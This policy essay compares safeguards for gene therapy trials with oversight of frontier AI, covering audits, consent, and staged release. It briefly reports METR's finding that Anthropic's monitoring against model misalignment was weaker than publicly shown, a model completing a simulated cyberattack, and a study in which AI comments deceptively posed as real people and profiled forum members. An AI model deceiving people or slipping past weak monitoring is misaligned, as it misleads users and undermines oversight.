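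In August, Anthropic published a further risk report of 186 pages. It covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In October, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

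METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the published report but showed them to METR, which concluded that the company's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for sharing unflattering material, and the episode is good evidence that an outside reviewer can find problems that the public cannot.

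It also shows how much this kind of review depends on the developer. Anthropic can decide how much METR sees and can stop cooperating if it dislikes the result. METR published its verdict on the situation in July in late October, a long delay for products that developers may change every week. METR could not have made Anthropic withdraw a model even if it had judged the risk high.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Legislators could partly address the secrecy problem by requiring every auditor to make such a statement. Readers would then know whether the redacted material affected the conclusions, without learning any trade secrets.

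### The audit bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are trying to make outside review compulsory. Their first attempt was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check developers' work, among the draft's main provisions. The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, which safety groups immediately opposed, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

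On July 23 the two of them and four colleagues introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. A federal under secretary would license and supervise the verification organizations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). All frontier developers would have to publish a report on the abilities and risks of each new or substantially modified model, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The largest companies would have the heaviest duties. According to an automated summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, the threshold for "very large" developers is $5 billion in revenue. The summary also lists annual third-party audits and conflict-of-interest rules for the auditors.

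In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" and its narrower limits on state law, but still wanted improvements. A senior OpenAI executive also endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Congress has not acted on any of this. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On November 19 a second bipartisan group announced an outline of its own plan, which is not yet a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

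How useful audits are will depend on the details of the requirement. In June OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that also included annual independent audits, and Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined it line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology. She found that the auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Nobody would check whether the company's public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Khan suggested that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over what to withhold.

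The FRONTIER Act could have a similar weakness, because it lets developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and their methods of preventing risk. ARI and its allies want the government to set the safety standards, which would at least let auditors measure a company against more than its own promises.

OpenAI's blueprint also calls for CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The FDA also has a deadline for reviewing a proposed trial, but it can halt the trial later. Without that power, CAISI would have little influence over a release if it had too few staff to finish on time. FDA officials told the Senate in 2000 that staff shortages had made them rely on researchers' written reports instead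 of inspecting trials in person.

| Review | Who reviews | What the public can see | Can the reviewer stop the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAC before October 1997 | Scientists and lay members | The proposed trial and the discussion | Yes, where the NIH's guidelines applied |
| RAC from October 2000 | Scientists and lay members | The proposed trial and the discussion | No, but researchers had to wait for its review |
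| Federal AI framework, 2026 | Officials from several offices | No published framework | No |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | A private group that Anthropic allows to see its material | METR's conclusions, but not all the evidence | No |

### Which conditions hold for AI

Of the five conditions for borrowing a medical rule, people's ability to refuse a risk matters least for outside review. Review is most valuable when people cannot refuse, because the reviewer may be the only person considering the danger on their behalf. Bystanders whom an AI model might harm cannot refuse the risk, which is a good reason to include lay members on review panels, as the RAC did.

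Review depends much more on a stable product. Axios reports that White House officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Officials are then more likely to test the version people will use, but they see it late, when a developer's employees may already have worked with it for some time. ARI's coalition wanted models examined before internal use as well. To cover later changes, a law could copy the rule that the RAC needed and require developers to return to the reviewer before they alter specified features, such as a safeguard against biological misuse or a model's ability to act without supervision.

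Reviewers must also be able to recognize a dangerous model, which is difficult when the science is unsettled. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop such measures with the companies it evaluates. Those companies have much of the expertise, so some cooperation is unavoidable, but they would also be helping to design the tests used to judge them. CAISI could reduce the risk of bias by publishing draft methods and inviting criticism from people with no stake in the results.

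Advance review matters more when exposure cannot be reversed, yet the federal framework excludes open-weight models, which need it most. American developers could submit these models for review before release, even though foreign developers could ignore an American scheme and testing cannot retrieve a model already on the internet.

No current AI arrangement in the table meets the last condition, an authority with both information and power. Legislators may not need to give the reviewer a full veto. The NIH's working group left the RAC in a purely advisory role but made researchers wait for its advice and answer it publicly. An AI law could likewise make a developer wait for an outside review and publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. This would be far weaker than requiring a license, and a determined company could still release a dangerous model. But the company would have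 to see the objections first, and courts and the public would have a record of what it knew.

### Whether a ban on equity could work

Penn's rule against owning shares in a sponsor was based on the assumption that someone else could run the trial. Penn could have asked a hospital with no stake in Genovo to treat the volunteers. But an AI developer's testers work for the company whose product they test, and technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. A rule as strict as Penn's would force many of those testers to give up their shares or their jobs.

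A developer could pay its safety testers only in cash and keep their bonuses independent of release dates. This would remove one temptation and might be worth doing for the few people who decide whether a model is safe enough. But their salaries and careers would still depend on the company's success, as would those of the managers who receive their findings. Cash-only pay might also drive experienced people to teams that still offered shares.

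Companies' promises to supervise themselves better don't help much either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in late September that covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves." Internal controls can catch careless mistakes, but they leave the final judgment with people who benefit from a release.

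A ban on equity is better suited to outside reviewers. Legislators could prohibit auditors and government evaluators from owning shares in a developer or consulting for it. They could also make reviewers wait a year before taking a job there, by analogy with the year in Penn's policy. The main drawback is that few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. The rules will probably need exceptions at first, and the regulator should publish each one with the reasons for it.

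An auditor paid by the developer it audits has a conflict of interest even if it owns no shares in the company. A developer that can choose and pay its auditor has reason to hire a lenient one, and the auditor has reason to be lenient to keep the work. A regulator could instead collect a fee from developers and assign the auditors itself. Khan suggests the government could also do the assessments directly, which might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers.

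Government evaluators would also have conflicts of interest. The administration that reviews these models also wants American companies to stay ahead, and it shortened its review period after worrying about competitiveness. Banning evaluators from owning shares in the companies cannot remove that interest. The best available protection is to publish the evaluators' reasoning, so that people outside the government can judge whether the evaluators were too lenient with a company.

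## Informed consent and disclosure of risk

Even after several committees approve a trial, researchers must tell each volunteer what they plan to do and what could go wrong, and the volunteer can refuse or leave. American law has required consent for experimental treatments since the 1960s, and the FDA began requiring it in writing in 1967. The consent form Gelsinger signed mentioned life-threatening harm but omitted the best evidence of it.

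### The Pennsylvania consent form

The researchers described three main risks. The adenovirus might inflame the liver, perhaps badly enough to cause life-threatening liver failure. The immune system might attack the virus and damage the liver in the process. Anyone who received the vector once would probably be unable to benefit from it later, because the body would recognize and destroy it. Steinbrook adds that the form mentioned a possible liver transplant and a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious complications, including death, from the study's liver biopsy.

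The researchers did not hide the possibility of death, and Gelsinger understood it. He told his father that, at worst, he could die and "maybe help doctors figure out a way to save sick babies."

The researchers did not update the consent form with what they learned after writing it. The FDA found that they never told new volunteers about the significant liver reactions in earlier ones, or about the clotting disorder in monkeys given the vector. They infused another person three weeks after the first of those monkeys received it, without changing the form. They also did not mention that most earlier volunteers had suffered long periods of chills, nausea and vomiting. In January 1999 Wilson told the FDA that he would stop enrolling people who took certain anti-seizure medicines, but he did not add the risk from these medicines to the form.

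Before the trial began, the FDA asked Wilson to tell volunteers not to donate blood, eggs or sperm, and to explain that the treatment might alter their reproductive cells. In October 1996 he confirmed in writing that he had added the instruction about donation to the consent form, but he had not, and the review boards never received a form that contained it. Wilson later conceded that the form should have included all of this information.

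The clotting disorder was the most serious omission, because Gelsinger's own blood clotted abnormally before his organs failed, while the form focused on his liver. A fair account would also have included the fact that the monkeys received about 17 times his dose. He might still have volunteered, but a general warning of liver failure is much easier to discount than a report that animals had died and that every member of an earlier group had a significant liver reaction. The Scientist's *Fixing gene therapy trials* reports that Alan Milstein, the Gelsinger family's lawyer, also objected to the form's comparison of gene therapy to a taxi delivering a healthy gene.

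The consent form disclosed in one sentence that Penn, Wilson and Genovo had "a financial interest in a successful outcome." Very few researchers told volunteers even that much at the time. But the sentence did not describe the interests or give their size, so a reader could not tell a token shareholding from the 30 percent of Genovo that Wilson and his family owned.

### Why the team enrolled adults with mild disease

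Wilson's team dropped its plan to treat dying newborns and chose adults with mild disease instead, because adults could decide for themselves whether to take part and harm from the vector would be easier to see in them. Arthur Caplan, a Penn bioethicist in Wilson's department, argued for the change, and Wilson said that families of sick children and outside specialists gave similar advice.

The objection is that these adults had much to lose and almost nothing to gain, whereas a dying newborn might have been saved. Most of the adults could manage their disease with diet and drugs, and the researchers told them not to expect lasting improvement. Participants also risked losing the chance to be treated with the same vector if it later proved effective.

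However, the first babies in a dose escalation trial would have received only a three-hundredth of the highest dose, which was unlikely to cure them, and their immune systems might then have blocked a second, larger infusion. Steinbrook thinks both choices can be justified and criticized.

The team justified exposing fairly healthy adults to an unknown risk by pointing to their ability to consent. That ability made enrolling adults easier to defend only if they were well informed, so each omission from the consent form weakened the case for enrolling them.

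### How the rules on consent changed

Raub (2000), a senior official at the Department of Health and Human Services, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2000 that the department would expect institutions to audit their records and confirm that volunteers had properly consented. In especially risky trials, it would expect IRBs to take further steps, such as watching the consent conversations. If a death or serious illness was linked to a trial, or to another trial that used similar techniques, researchers would have to ask current volunteers to consent again in writing.

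The administration also planned to ask Congress to authorize fines of up to $250,000 for researchers and $1 million for institutions that repeatedly broke the rules. Congress evidently had not done so by 2007, since Steinbrook found no new federal law that had resulted from Gelsinger's death.

In December 2003, the RAC endorsed more detailed, nonbinding NIH guidance that addressed several of Penn's failures. The guidance describes consent as a conversation and the form as a record of it. It advises researchers to let people take the form home, consider having someone other than the patient's own doctor explain the study, and return to volunteers when new information might change their minds. It also advises against writing "You understand that," because researchers need to find out whether the volunteer does understand. Its sample disclosure, which is much more informative than Penn's sentence,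 states that the investigator owns stock, could make more money if the product works, and may not always be able to keep this from affecting the study.

Penn increased the full-time staff of the office that supports its review boards from 5 to 23 between 1998 and 2005. Caplan told WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still* that researchers running first trials in people now state as emphatically as they can that they expect no benefit, but he was not sure volunteers read the consent forms. Milstein thought consent had changed little by 2007, when Jolee Mohr died after taking part in a gene therapy trial for arthritis.

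### Mistaking a safety study for treatment

People who join a trial often believe its main purpose is to treat them. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues named this the therapeutic misconception in 1982. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three forms of it. A volunteer may think the doctors will adjust the treatment to her needs, may not realize that the trial exists to produce knowledge, or may expect too much benefit because she misunderstands how the research works.

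Jesse Gelsinger did not expect a cure, but his father, Paul, wrote that conversations with Mark Batshaw, one of the lead researchers, had persuaded him that the treatment was working. Paul learned only at the RAC's meeting in December 1999 that it had not worked in anyone.

Consent forms encouraged such mistakes. *Consent Forms and the Therapeutic Misconception* (King, Henderson and colleagues, 2005) examined 321 forms from American gene therapy trials between 1990 and August 2000, more than 90 percent of those that qualified for the study. Pairs of researchers read each form and answered 94 questions about it. Almost all the trials were at an early stage, when participants are unlikely to benefit.

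| What King and colleagues looked for | Number of forms |
|---|---|
| Described a possible direct benefit, such as a smaller tumor or a longer life | 315 of 321 |
| Left the likelihood of benefit vague ("you may or may not benefit") | 267 of 321 |
| Described benefit as unlikely | 45 of 321 |
| Did not explain dose escalation, among trials that used it | 85 of 174 |

Many of the forms were inconsistent. In one phase I form, the researchers hoped to "improve your symptoms and prolong your life," but wrote in the benefits section that nobody could predict any benefits. Fifteen forms contained a flat statement that the volunteer would not benefit, but nine of those offered a benefit elsewhere. The failure to explain dose escalation is especially worrying because volunteers who do not know about it cannot ask which group they are joining, and the last groups face the most danger.

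By this standard, Penn's form was better than most because it told volunteers not to expect lasting improvement. Its faults were in its disclosure of risks. The sample ends in August 2000, so it cannot show whether the later reforms improved consent forms. Forms for phase I trials had already become somewhat less optimistic during the 1990s.

*Uncertain benefit*, a study of the researchers who ran these trials, found that half of them expected their volunteers to benefit directly. Their accounts of what they told volunteers resembled the wording of their consent forms, so the wording probably matters even if volunteers never read it.

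Scholars disagree about whether all such optimism is a mistake. *More than one and less than many* explains that some patients join early trials because they see a chance of benefit, even after researchers have told them that it is very small. A patient has the misconception if she does not know the odds or thinks the researchers designed the trial around her, but not if she knows the odds and hopes to beat them.

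Christopher and colleagues tested a way to correct the misconception. They asked 154 patients to consider joining an imaginary trial for their own disease, and first showed about half of them a 12-minute presentation on why trials use random assignment and fixed doses. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more misconception, the group that saw the presentation scored about 25 and the others about 31. Roughly half of each group was willing to join. This is mildly reassuring, because researchers have long feared that honesty would deter people from joining their trials. But the study was too small to rule out a modest drop, and the patients weren't deciding about a real treatment.

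### Whether better forms improve understanding

Volunteers understand some parts of consent better than others. In *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) combined 103 studies and estimated that about three-quarters of participants knew they could withdraw at any time. An earlier review put the figure at 44 percent. The difference suggests that these estimates depend heavily on the questions asked and the studies included.

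A 2004 review by James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel could not establish whether videos, longer discussions or quizzes improved understanding. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 methods that researchers had tested in randomized trials. Rewritten forms appeared to raise understanding scores by an average of 1.73 standard deviations, a very large effect.

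Most of that improvement came from simulations, in which people read about a trial they were not going to join. The average gain was 2.23 standard deviations in simulations but 0.57 in real trials, and the gain in real trials could have been due to chance. Understanding improved significantly in 8 of 15 simulated tests but only 1 of 7 real ones. The one successful real test asked new mothers to opt out of a study instead of opting in, which is not really a rewritten form.

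Conversation looks more promising. In one real trial with 230 cancer patients, a phone call from a nurse raised the average score from 66 to 83 percent. Longer discussions produced a significant improvement in three of six tests. Six is a small number, and the review gives two different estimates of the average effect, but both are clearly positive.

In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) rewrote a 21-page consent form from a stroke drug trial in plain language, once at 14 pages and once at 3. They assigned 334 American adults to read one version and answer 14 questions from memory.

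| Form | Words | Average score | Could name the drug's most common risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 21 pages | 7,080 | 65.7% | 31.1% |
| Medium, 14 pages | 3,941 | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| Short, 3 pages | 1,376 | 69.3% | 57.3% |

The short form's average score was not significantly better than the long one's, so shortening a form is not enough to improve understanding. The medium form kept the detail but used simpler sentences, tables and timelines. This was another simulation with healthy people, so the gain might be smaller among real patients. Even under these favorable conditions, nearly a third of those who read the best form could not name the most common risk. Yet about 95 percent of all readers felt well informed, so self-reports are a poor measure of understanding.

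### People who use AI models

Of the people an AI model may harm, its users are most like trial volunteers, because the developer can contact them and most can refuse to use the model. But they usually agree to terms of service that nobody discusses with them, in a contract that covers safety alongside payment, data and legal liability. Emanuel and colleagues note that people who receive a summary with a standard consent form routinely ignore the full form. There is little reason to expect new chatbot users to read more carefully.

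A law could require developers to provide a separate safety notice and test whether readers understand it. A trial like Emanuel's needs only a few hundred people and a short quiz. The developer could publish the share of readers who can name the product's main risks, and a regulator could set a minimum. This would be better than prescribing the wording, because a company can follow a wording rule and still produce text that readers don't understand.

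The notice should also describe serious incidents with earlier versions and the safety tests the current one did badly on. Users would learn more from this evidence than from a warning that a chatbot can make mistakes, which, like Penn's warning about the liver, is of little use. Some people who confide in a chatbot may also assume that its makers designed it to look after them, as a therapist would. They need to know whether anyone has tested it for that purpose.

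Developers may change a model every week, and asking for new consent each time would teach users to click without reading. A significant event is a better trigger, as in the plan Raub described. A developer could notify users again after a serious incident or the removal of a safeguard, and let them keep the old version for a while.

Consent means much less when people stand to lose a lot by refusing. An employee whose company requires an AI tool may have to choose between the tool and her job, and a job applicant may not know that software ranked him. Disclosure still helps them, because someone who knows that an AI system affected a decision can challenge the decision or complain to a regulator. But legislators should not assume that people who don't object have agreed.

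### People in experiments they do not know about

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether AI models could change people's opinions. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a second model guessed the member's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts so that the first could tailor its argument to them. In their instructions to the second model, the researchers falsely stated that the members had consented.

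The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. A university ethics commission had advised the researchers to follow those rules and inform participants as far as possible, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched to personalized arguments without consulting the commission again. Wilson's team had likewise changed its protocol without properly telling its reviewers.

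The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that society needed to know how persuasive AI could be. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

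The researchers were right that some experiments depend on concealment. Christopher and colleagues did not tell their patients that what they saw was assigned at random, or that half of them would get the extra explanation. But those patients had agreed to join a study. The Zurich team could have recruited people willing to debate online without knowing which opponents were machines. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on members. Both methods are less realistic than a secret test, but that does not justify deceiving people about sexual violence.

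The rules of medical consent apply to such experiments almost unchanged. The researchers chose their subjects one by one and could have contacted each of them, and the work was not urgent. Where secrecy is essential and the risk is low, an independent board could allow the secrecy on condition that the researchers tell every subject afterwards. The board's decision would have to be binding, unlike the Zurich commission's advice.

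Consent rules are harder to apply to companies. In 2012 Facebook altered what nearly 700,000 users saw to test whether this changed their moods, and relied on its general data policy as consent. American rules on research with people mainly cover federally funded studies and FDA-regulated products, so they did not bind Facebook. AI developers also test different versions of their products on users, and most of these tests are harmless, such as trying a new menu design. A law could exempt the harmless tests and require consent for experiments meant to change people's beliefs, moods or dependence on the product.

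### People who cannot opt out

Someone whose hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted attack never accepted any terms. A developer also could not ask everyone who might suffer if its model helped to start an epidemic. If it had to, a single refusal would block the release, and no technology could meet that standard. Individual consent is therefore impossible, and disclosing the risk does people little good when they cannot avoid it. It remains unsettled who may accept such a risk on other people's behalf, and on what terms.

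One candidate is public deliberation, in which organizers could choose a few hundred people by lot, give them time with experts and critics, and ask what risks they would accept. The evidence that conversation improves understanding suggests that such a group could be far better informed than the average user. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behavior, but not on whether to release it. A panel also cannot give up other people's right to object, and developers can ignore its advice. Deliberation is good at bringing out objections but does not ensure that anyone acts on them. The RAC, for example, publicly debated whether to enroll adults with mild disease and then approved the trial anyway.

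Legislatures have a stronger claim, because voters can remove their members and laws bind everyone in the country. Societies already accept risks from power plants and air traffic in this way. But legislators, like volunteers, need the evidence. The White House has not published its framework for testing frontier models, so neither voters nor most developers can judge the standard that officials apply. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, and its failure to act does not amount to consent. No national legislature represents the foreigners a model might harm, so even a careful American law would need international agreements alongside it.

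Liability lets a developer go ahead but makes it pay for any harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful and gives victims some compensation. But a case can end in a private settlement before any court examines the evidence, as the Gelsinger family's did. Steinbrook cites an analysis predicting that such lawsuits would make review boards more legalistic without protecting volunteers any better. Emanuel and colleagues blame worries about liability for the length of consent forms.

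Victims of AI harm may also be unable to prove which model caused it, and a very large disaster could cost more than the developer owns. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a major accident, and AI developers could do the same. This would help with harms that money can repair, but nobody can compensate the dead. A developer that expects to be bankrupt after a catastrophe also has little reason to spend more on preventing a worse one.

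The most complete proposal comes from Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he argued that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society, because some of its effects become known only through use. He listed 16 conditions for doing this responsibly. Some concern the technology, such as containing its risks and being able to stop the experiment. Others are meant to protect what individual consent would protect if it were possible to obtain. The table applies five of the 16 conditions to the Penn trial and to the release of a frontier model in the United States.

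| Van de Poel's condition | Penn trial | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| The people exposed are informed | Partly, since the form omitted important evidence | Partly, through developers' reports, but the federal testing framework is unpublished |
| A democratically legitimate body approves | Yes, the FDA and the RAC | No federal approval is required by law |
| The people exposed can influence the experiment | Very little | Very little, except through politics |
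| They can withdraw | Yes, until the infusion | Users can, but bystanders cannot |
| Harm is reversible or compensated | Not reversible, and the family had to sue | Sometimes reversible, and victims must sue |

Van de Poel's list is more useful than a demand for consent because it shows which conditions are missing. A legislature could provide approval, information and compensation, and it could give the public a formal say, for example by requiring developers to answer objections before a release. But it cannot give bystanders a way to withdraw, so the other conditions would have to be stricter, and the list does not specify by how much.

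The rules for releasing a model should depend on how bad the harm could be. If a model might cause losses that insurance can cover, a legislature could reasonably allow its release with published test results and compulsory insurance. If it might help someone kill thousands of people, compensation would not be enough, and the law would need to set the highest acceptable risk beforehand. That limit would be of little use without a reliable way to measure the risk, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase. Until developers can measure the risk better, legislators who allow such a model's release would be accepting a risk of unknown size on everyone else's behalf, and they should tell the public that.

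## Staged trials and staged release

When nobody can measure a danger in advance, medical researchers expose a few people first and add more only if those few stay well. AI developers similarly give a small group access to a model before releasing it to the public. In both fields, a first stage without problems is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and it provides almost no evidence that some of the worst harms from AI won't occur.

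### How dose escalation works

Researchers use animal experiments to choose a first dose well below any that did harm, then raise it from group to group, waiting between groups (three weeks in Penn's plan). They can also leave time between people in the same group, so that a fast reaction harms only the first person. A 2006 London trial is the standard example of the danger of skipping this second wait. Doctors gave six healthy men an experimental antibody, TGN1412, about ten minutes apart, and all six suffered organ failure. They survived, and European regulators afterwards advised researchers to leave time between volunteers in first trials in humans.

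Waiting between patients helps only if the harm appears before the next patient is treated. Gelsinger was confused within about 18 hours of treatment, so a gap of a few days would have protected anyone due to follow him. The leukemia in the French trial took years to develop, so no practical gap could have protected the other children.

Researchers fix a stopping rule in advance because they will be tempted to explain away a bad result once years of work depend on the outcome. Cancer researchers often use a simple version, the 3+3 design. Three people receive a dose, and if none has a severe reaction, the next three receive a higher one. If one of the three reacts severely, three more people receive the same dose, and the team raises the dose only if none of them does. The team stops raising the dose if two people react severely at the same level.

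This rule lets some dangerous doses through. If a dose severely harms 30 percent of people, a team following the 3+3 design will go on to a higher dose about half the time. Penn's stricter rule required the trial to halt after a single Grade III reaction, but the same dose would still have passed in a group of three about a third of the time.

Many larger trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, a committee of doctors and statisticians who do not run the trial. They examine results as they arrive and can see which patients received the treatment and which a placebo, even when the investigators cannot. They then advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. An independent board might have interpreted Penn's stopping rule more strictly than the investigators did, but it would have needed accurate reports from them.

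### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a treatment causes a severe reaction in a fraction *p* of people, and that one person's outcome does not affect another's. The chance that *n* people all escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. The bound is the highest rate that the evidence doesn't rule out, and the true rate may be far lower.

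| People with no severe reaction | Highest true rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Seventeen people received the vector before Gelsinger, and none had a life-threatening reaction. Their experience could not rule out a risk as high as about one in six. That limit is too low for Gelsinger's dose, because it assumes all the doses were equally dangerous. Only one of the 17 had received his dose, and one person's good outcome cannot rule out a risk as high as 95 percent.

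The last step raised the dose from 2 × 10¹¹ to 6 × 10¹¹ particles per kilogram. Whether a threefold increase is cautious depends on how steeply toxicity rises with dose, which the trial was meant to establish. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk at the fifth level was 1 percent. At the sixth level it would be 3 percent if risk rises in proportion to dose, but 27 percent if it rises with the cube of the dose. Toxicity from these vectors does rise steeply, so the results from volunteers at lower doses had given Penn's researchers little information about the top one.

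Testing each dose on more people would have helped, but it would have been slow. Ruling out a 10 percent risk takes 29 people at a single dose, and Penn's whole trial enrolled only 18.

The milder reactions were much more informative. All four people in the fourth group had Grade III liver reactions. When everyone in a group reacts, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/*n*) on the true rate, which is 47 percent for four people. Penn therefore had strong evidence that the vector often injured the liver at a tenth of Gelsinger's dose, but almost no evidence that the top dose would not kill. A stopping rule based on lesser injuries uses the stronger evidence, but it assumes that those injuries predict graver ones. That was only partly true here, because Gelsinger died of an immune reaction throughout his body.

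### What officials tightened after 1999

In March 2000 the FDA told sponsors of gene therapy trials to submit their monitoring plans. In June the NIH, which had previously concentrated on large trials, extended a similar demand to the early trials it funded. The NIH's working group said in July that if a volunteer died or nearly died, researchers running similar trials should pause them, where appropriate, until someone could rule out a connection with the treatment.

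These measures made it more likely that someone would notice a warning and act on it, which Penn had failed to do. But a first group of three people is still too small to reveal much, however good the monitoring plan, and the first person to receive a new vector still has no earlier recipient to learn from.

### The death in the CAP-002 trial

In September 2025 a girl under four became the first person to receive CAP-002, a gene therapy from the American company Capsida Biotherapeutics. She died about 65 hours later. The New England Journal of Medicine published a report of her case on December 2, 2026. *又一女童基因治疗后死亡，顶刊披露* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes the report in detail.

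The girl had a disorder caused by a fault in the gene STXBP1, which left her brain cells short of a protein they need. She had seizures, had learned to walk between the ages of two and three, and never spoke. CAP-002 was meant to carry a working copy of the gene into her brain. Capsida had altered the shell of an AAV so that it would attach to ADAM15, a protein on the cells lining the brain's blood vessels, and pass through those cells into the brain. More efficient delivery would allow a lower dose, which the company expected to be safer.

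The animal results supported this. Capsida gave monkeys 3.8, 5.9 or 7.4 × 10¹³ copies of the vector per kilogram. All survived to the planned end of the study, and the researchers found no problems with their blood clotting, nerves or organs that they could attribute to the drug. The girl received the lowest of these doses, about half the highest. A gene therapy specialist told Huxiu that most serious reactions to AAVs had occurred at doses above 10¹⁴, nearly three times hers.

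She tolerated the infusion well. Within 24 hours she was flushed, vomiting, drowsy and trembling. By 48 hours she was struggling to breathe, and a scan an hour later showed swelling deep in her brain. Fluid leaked from blood vessels throughout her body. Her doctors treated her for a suspected inflammatory reaction but could not stabilize her.

The autopsy showed that the vector had collected in the lining of her blood vessels, especially in the brain and lungs, and that the smallest veins had broken down. It did not show the immune, clotting or liver damage that had killed other patients after AAV treatment. Almost none of the vector had reached the brain cells it was designed for. The feature that was supposed to make a low dose effective may have concentrated the vector where it did the most damage.

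Researchers then repeated the monkey experiments with a higher dose and different preventive medicines, and examined the animals' brains after three days. 虎嗅网's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026) reports that this time they found localized brain swelling and that one monkey died. The earlier assessments were done months after treatment, so they may have missed short-lived swelling. But the researchers changed several conditions at once, so nobody can yet say which change led to the different result.

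Capsida had planned to treat around 12 children, according to BioPharma Dive, but it stopped after treating one. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the company paused the trial without an order from regulators. In May 2026 it closed the trial for good, along with a trial of CAP-003, a Parkinson's treatment that used the same viral shell and that no patient had yet received. The NIH's working group had recommended this kind of pause across similar trials.

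The staged design worked as intended by limiting the harm to one child, but it could not prevent her death, because the danger came from a property of the new vector that no earlier test had revealed. One death also could not establish how dangerous CAP-002 was, since a severe reaction in the only person treated is consistent with any true rate of such reactions above 5 percent. Capsida had to decide whether to stop without knowing whether the girl had been exceptionally unlucky, and it was right not to treat more children to find out.

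Stopping gave investigators time, but they also needed evidence. In May, Capsida still had no explanation and said the hospital had declined to share autopsy tissue, according to STAT's *Capsida says it still doesn’t know what caused gene therapy death*. The full findings came 14 months after the death.

### Staged release from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI introduced many people to staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text it was given. The company feared that people would use it for spam, impersonation and false news. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, followed by two larger ones in May and August. It released the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

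GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, but its release resembled dose escalation quite closely. OpenAI released a more capable model at each stage, just as each successive group at Penn received a larger dose, and it waited between stages and looked for harm. However, anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could withhold the next model but could not recall the ones it had already released.

Developers of closed models now more often vary who gets access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations and withheld it from the public because it could attack computer systems. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it on a simulated 32-step attack against a small company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

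The first users of such a model differ from trial volunteers, who take a risk so that later patients can benefit. The organizations with early access to Mythos Preview got the chance to find and repair their own weaknesses, while any risk from misuse fell mostly on people outside the group.

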